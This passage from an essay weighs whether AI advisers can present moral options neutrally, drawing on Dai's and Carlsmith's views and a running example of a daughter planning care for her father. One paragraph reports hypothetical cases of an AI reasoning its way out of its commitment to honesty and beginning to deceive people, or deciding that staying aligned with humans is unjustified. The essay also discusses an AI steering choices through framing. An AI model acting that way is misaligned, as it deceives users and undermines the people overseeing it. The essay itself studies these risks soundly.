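4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on the problems.
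5. AI systems defer to their users, enough users care about philosophy to solve the problems eventually, and nothing terrible happens in the meantime.

The fifth is Christiano's division of labour on a larger scale. Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong with any of the five, because companies compete, countries coordinate badly, and people's values are easy to corrupt.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about the fifth. Dai replied that a deferential AI would have to ask its users about many things it was unsure of, and that the questions themselves could change what users value. Shah thought a cautious AI could hold back risky questions until it had helped people understand how values become corrupted. Their underlying disagreement was about whether a deferential AI could help with philosophy at all. Dai pointed out that understanding philosophical reasoning, which he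 calls metaphilosophy, is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is bad at philosophy won't be much help with it.

Dai has since argued that AI is likely to be worse at philosophy than at science or coding. Training requires either huge amounts of data or quick, cheap feedback, and he thinks philosophy provides neither. He also worries that AI could slow philosophy down by persuading people that its bad ideas, or their own, are good. For example, an assistant might tell the daughter that the man who wanted to die at home no longer exists, without either of them noticing that the same argument would also support clearly false conclusions.

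Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It points out that philosophy could move quickly because it doesn't depend on experiments, and it expects AIs to get closer than humans to the right answers on important moral questions, even if they don't reach them. Dai has also said it is plausible that AI will speed up philosophy more than science, because scientists have to wait for results. But the lack of experiments also supports his worry, because it lets an AI produce arguments faster and makes it harder for people to tell which ones are good.

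Even a deferential assistant that was good at philosophy couldn't show the daughter every argument. Dai notes that the number of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially. If an argument has three objections, each objection has three replies, and so on for ten rounds, there are 88,572 objections and replies. A page with room for 20 would include about one in 4,400. Dai adds that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions, so a longer page might not help her much.

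One reader of Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* complained that metaphilosophy is so broad that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. This seems a fair criticism of "solve metaphilosophy" as a research project, but it doesn't make an assistant with poor judgement any safer to rely on.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, takes a middle position in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He starts from the fact that we learn concepts such as honesty from familiar cases and then have to extend them to unfamiliar ones. Philosophers often do this by looking for a reflective equilibrium. AI systems will have to extend concepts constantly, since they will face decisions unlike any that people have faced.

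Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. Suppose someone asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Several ways of extending our existing moral practices might be equally defensible, but we could still care a lot about whether an AI extends them our way.

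He says an AI needs both the capability to do this kind of philosophy and the disposition to do it. He expects very advanced AIs to have the capability by default, though perhaps later than we would like. He is more worried about disposition, because an AI could know exactly how people would extend a concept and not care.

Carlsmith also thinks people can exaggerate how much philosophy AI safety requires. An AI doesn't need a sophisticated theory to know that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. When it isn't sure, it can often ask. And people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, without permanently ruining the future.

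His main exception is manipulation. We don't have a good account of which kinds of influence are manipulative, and a very capable AI would be able to predict people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can. Suppose the assistant has written two accurate summaries for the daughter. It can predict that she will choose the care home if she reads one and take her father in if she reads the other. Asking her which she would prefer to read doesn't solve the problem, because her answer will depend on how the assistant describes them.

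This is much harder than framing is for today's assistants. A developer can now truthfully say that nobody knew which way a summary would push her. An assistant that did know would be choosing her decision when it chose its wording, even if it didn't want to influence her. It could pick a summary at random, give her both, or write a third that it expects her to still think fair in a year. Each option depends on a view about what it means to respect someone's judgement, so the assistant needs an opinion about manipulation even if it can do without one about fathers and promises.

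Carlsmith thinks building an AI that handles such cases well is mostly a version of a familiar problem, getting good work from an AI in fields where experiments can't quickly show who is right. Ethics may be harder than the other fields because philosophers can reach a consensus and still not know whether it is true, whereas forecasters eventually find out what happened. He suggests training AIs on excellent examples of people extending a concept in a real situation, having the best human judges evaluate the AIs' reasoning, using other AIs to help those judges, and studying what AIs conclude when they have time to reflect.

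### Dai's reply

Dai replied to the essay with five concerns:

- Human examples and evaluations are slow and expensive, and nothing finally settles whether they are right. Developers may not find out that their AIs are bad at philosophy until it is too late to pause.
- Human judges may not be reliable when an AI far more capable than they are is optimising for their approval.
- Methods for using AI to help people supervise AI have been disappointing so far, and philosophy may be especially difficult for them.
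- An AI could seem competent at philosophy while missing important parts of it.
- Philosophers disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers seem to have to choose between imposing their own tradition on everybody, having AI reproduce the whole range of traditions, and some compromise between the two. Dai finds none of these acceptable.

The last concern matters most for neutrality. Carlsmith compares "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whom an AI should be aligned with, but he leaves the first question open. That may be reasonable in an essay about safety, since followers of almost any tradition would want an AI not to deceive them. A neutral adviser can't leave it open for long. If a Confucian and a utilitarian extend the idea of a promise differently, the assistant can't decide what to do by following "the way people would extend it."

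Still, an adviser has an easier task than an AI that shapes the whole future. It can draw on the tradition of whoever it is advising, whether that is the daughter or another family, and a mistake in one conversation usually isn't permanent. It needs its own method mainly to decide what to show her.

### Five plans out of a million

Suppose the daughter wants her father to stay at home with a carer. The assistant finds 50 suitable carers, 40 weekly rotas, 25 ways to pay and 20 ways to introduce the arrangement to him. These combine into a million possible plans, and she asks for the best five.

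The argument that every selection needs a standard of relevance applies here too, but she can't look over the options the assistant rejected. Checking that a proof is valid can be much easier than finding it, but to check that these five options are the best, she would have to compare them with the other 999,995.

The daughter could introduce the carer to her father as a lodger. He would probably accept a lodger happily but might send a carer away. An assistant with no feel for ethics would treat this lie as a minor detail, like which day the carer starts. But some people would never lie to a parent, while others think a kind lie is harmless when someone has dementia. To notice that the lie matters, the assistant needs philosophical skill, which includes stating views accurately, seeing what follows from them, spotting bad arguments and recognising an old problem in a new situation. It doesn't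 need a philosophical opinion, meaning a belief about which view is right. It can ask the daughter whether she would be willing to tell the lie and, if she says no, drop the 50,000 plans that involve it.

Questions like this can rule out many of the plans. If each answer eliminated half of those remaining, 18 questions would reduce a million plans to about four. But the plans differ in far more than 18 ways, and the assistant has to decide which differences to ask about. If it never asks about the lie, it will follow its own default on that issue. So it needs some opinions about which differences are important, although it can base them partly on what people in families like hers tend to care about.

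Summarizing a long debate in one page requires more judgement. The assistant has to leave out objections that someone has already answered well, and people on the losing side often think their objections still hold. An editor at a philosophy journal makes the same kind of judgement when she rejects an article for its bad argument even though she agrees with its conclusion. She needs opinions about arguments, but she can keep them largely separate from her opinions about abortion or God.

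Someone can have the skill to present a view without holding it, as good teachers do. In his textbook *Learning from Arguments*, the philosopher Daniel Korman argues in separate chapters that abortion is immoral, that God doesn't exist and that nobody can know anything about the world around them. He accepts the conclusions of two chapters, is undecided about three and is certain that five are wrong. Readers have to guess which are which, and they get serious arguments even for the views he rejects.

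Korman's book doesn't show that an assistant could present views fairly without having any opinions, since Korman has plenty of his own. His readers can examine each argument and look for a better version elsewhere, but they can't tell from the book which arguments he considered and left out. A student can easily make up for those omissions by taking another course, but if the daughter and everyone she knows use the same assistant, they may have nothing comparable to turn to.

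Skill may also be hard to separate from opinion in practice. An assistant that is good at finding weak arguments can examine the arguments for its own rules. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and begins to deceive people. An assistant could abandon a rule against taking sides in the same way. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai suggests that an AI that is better than humans at philosophy and strategy may find it hard to justify staying aligned with them. One reader replied that this may depend on thinking of AI systems as natural agents. Either way, developers can't assume that a more skilled assistant will be more reticent, so they would have to train and test for both skill and reticence.

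### Several assistants, stated assumptions and a choice of method

If every selection reflects some opinions, users could compare selections that start from different opinions. In an interview with Forethought, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein discussed training AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs, and looking for conclusions they converge on. This resembles the panel of AI mentors from different traditions that Volkman and Gabriels proposed, but the AIs Adelstein discussed would differ in how they reason as well as in what they value. The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AIs can evaluate one another's philosophy well enough for this to work.

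Agreement among the AIs is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five assistants has a 30% chance of overlooking the plan that would suit the daughter best. If their mistakes are independent, all five overlook it about 0.2% of the time. But if they learned from much the same text, and a shared blind spot accounts for 20 of those 30 percentage points, all five overlook it about 20% of the time. Their agreement would then make her much more confident than she should be.

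Having several assistants also makes it easy for people to look for one that agrees with them. The daughter's brother could keep asking until an assistant told him what he already thought. Dai points out that AIs could also give very different answers to different people, and wonders what Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy.

Asking the assistant to state its assumptions takes less work. It could tell her that it dropped 50,000 plans because they involved lying to her father and 300,000 because his savings would run out within four years. She might then reply that four years is long enough. This works only for assumptions the assistant can identify. A full list for a million plans would also need to be summarized, which means choosing again what to leave out.

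She could also ask to see 100 rejected plans at random. If 5% of the rejects were of a kind she cares about, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only one reject in a thousand was a mistake, she would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. Random checks can therefore reveal that a whole type of plan is missing, but they would require her to read 100 plans and would usually miss a single excellent one.

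Finally, she could choose the method herself. The assistant might offer to rank plans by her father's comfort, by his old wishes or by her religion's teaching about parents. This suits someone who already trusts an authority, because she can name it without help. It is less useful to someone who doesn't know how to choose, and Dai thinks most people lack both the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. That is a harsh judgement, and it isn't obvious who would be entitled to choose for them. But if the assistant can predict how its descriptions of the methods will affect her choice, letting her choose doesn't remove its influence.

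These remedies work better together. The assistant could state its main filters, show a few randomly chosen plans it rejected, and let her brother answer the same questions separately to get his own five plans. If a plan appears on both lists, they could discuss it first. If none does, comparing their answers would show them where they disagree, as long as the assistant asked about the right things.
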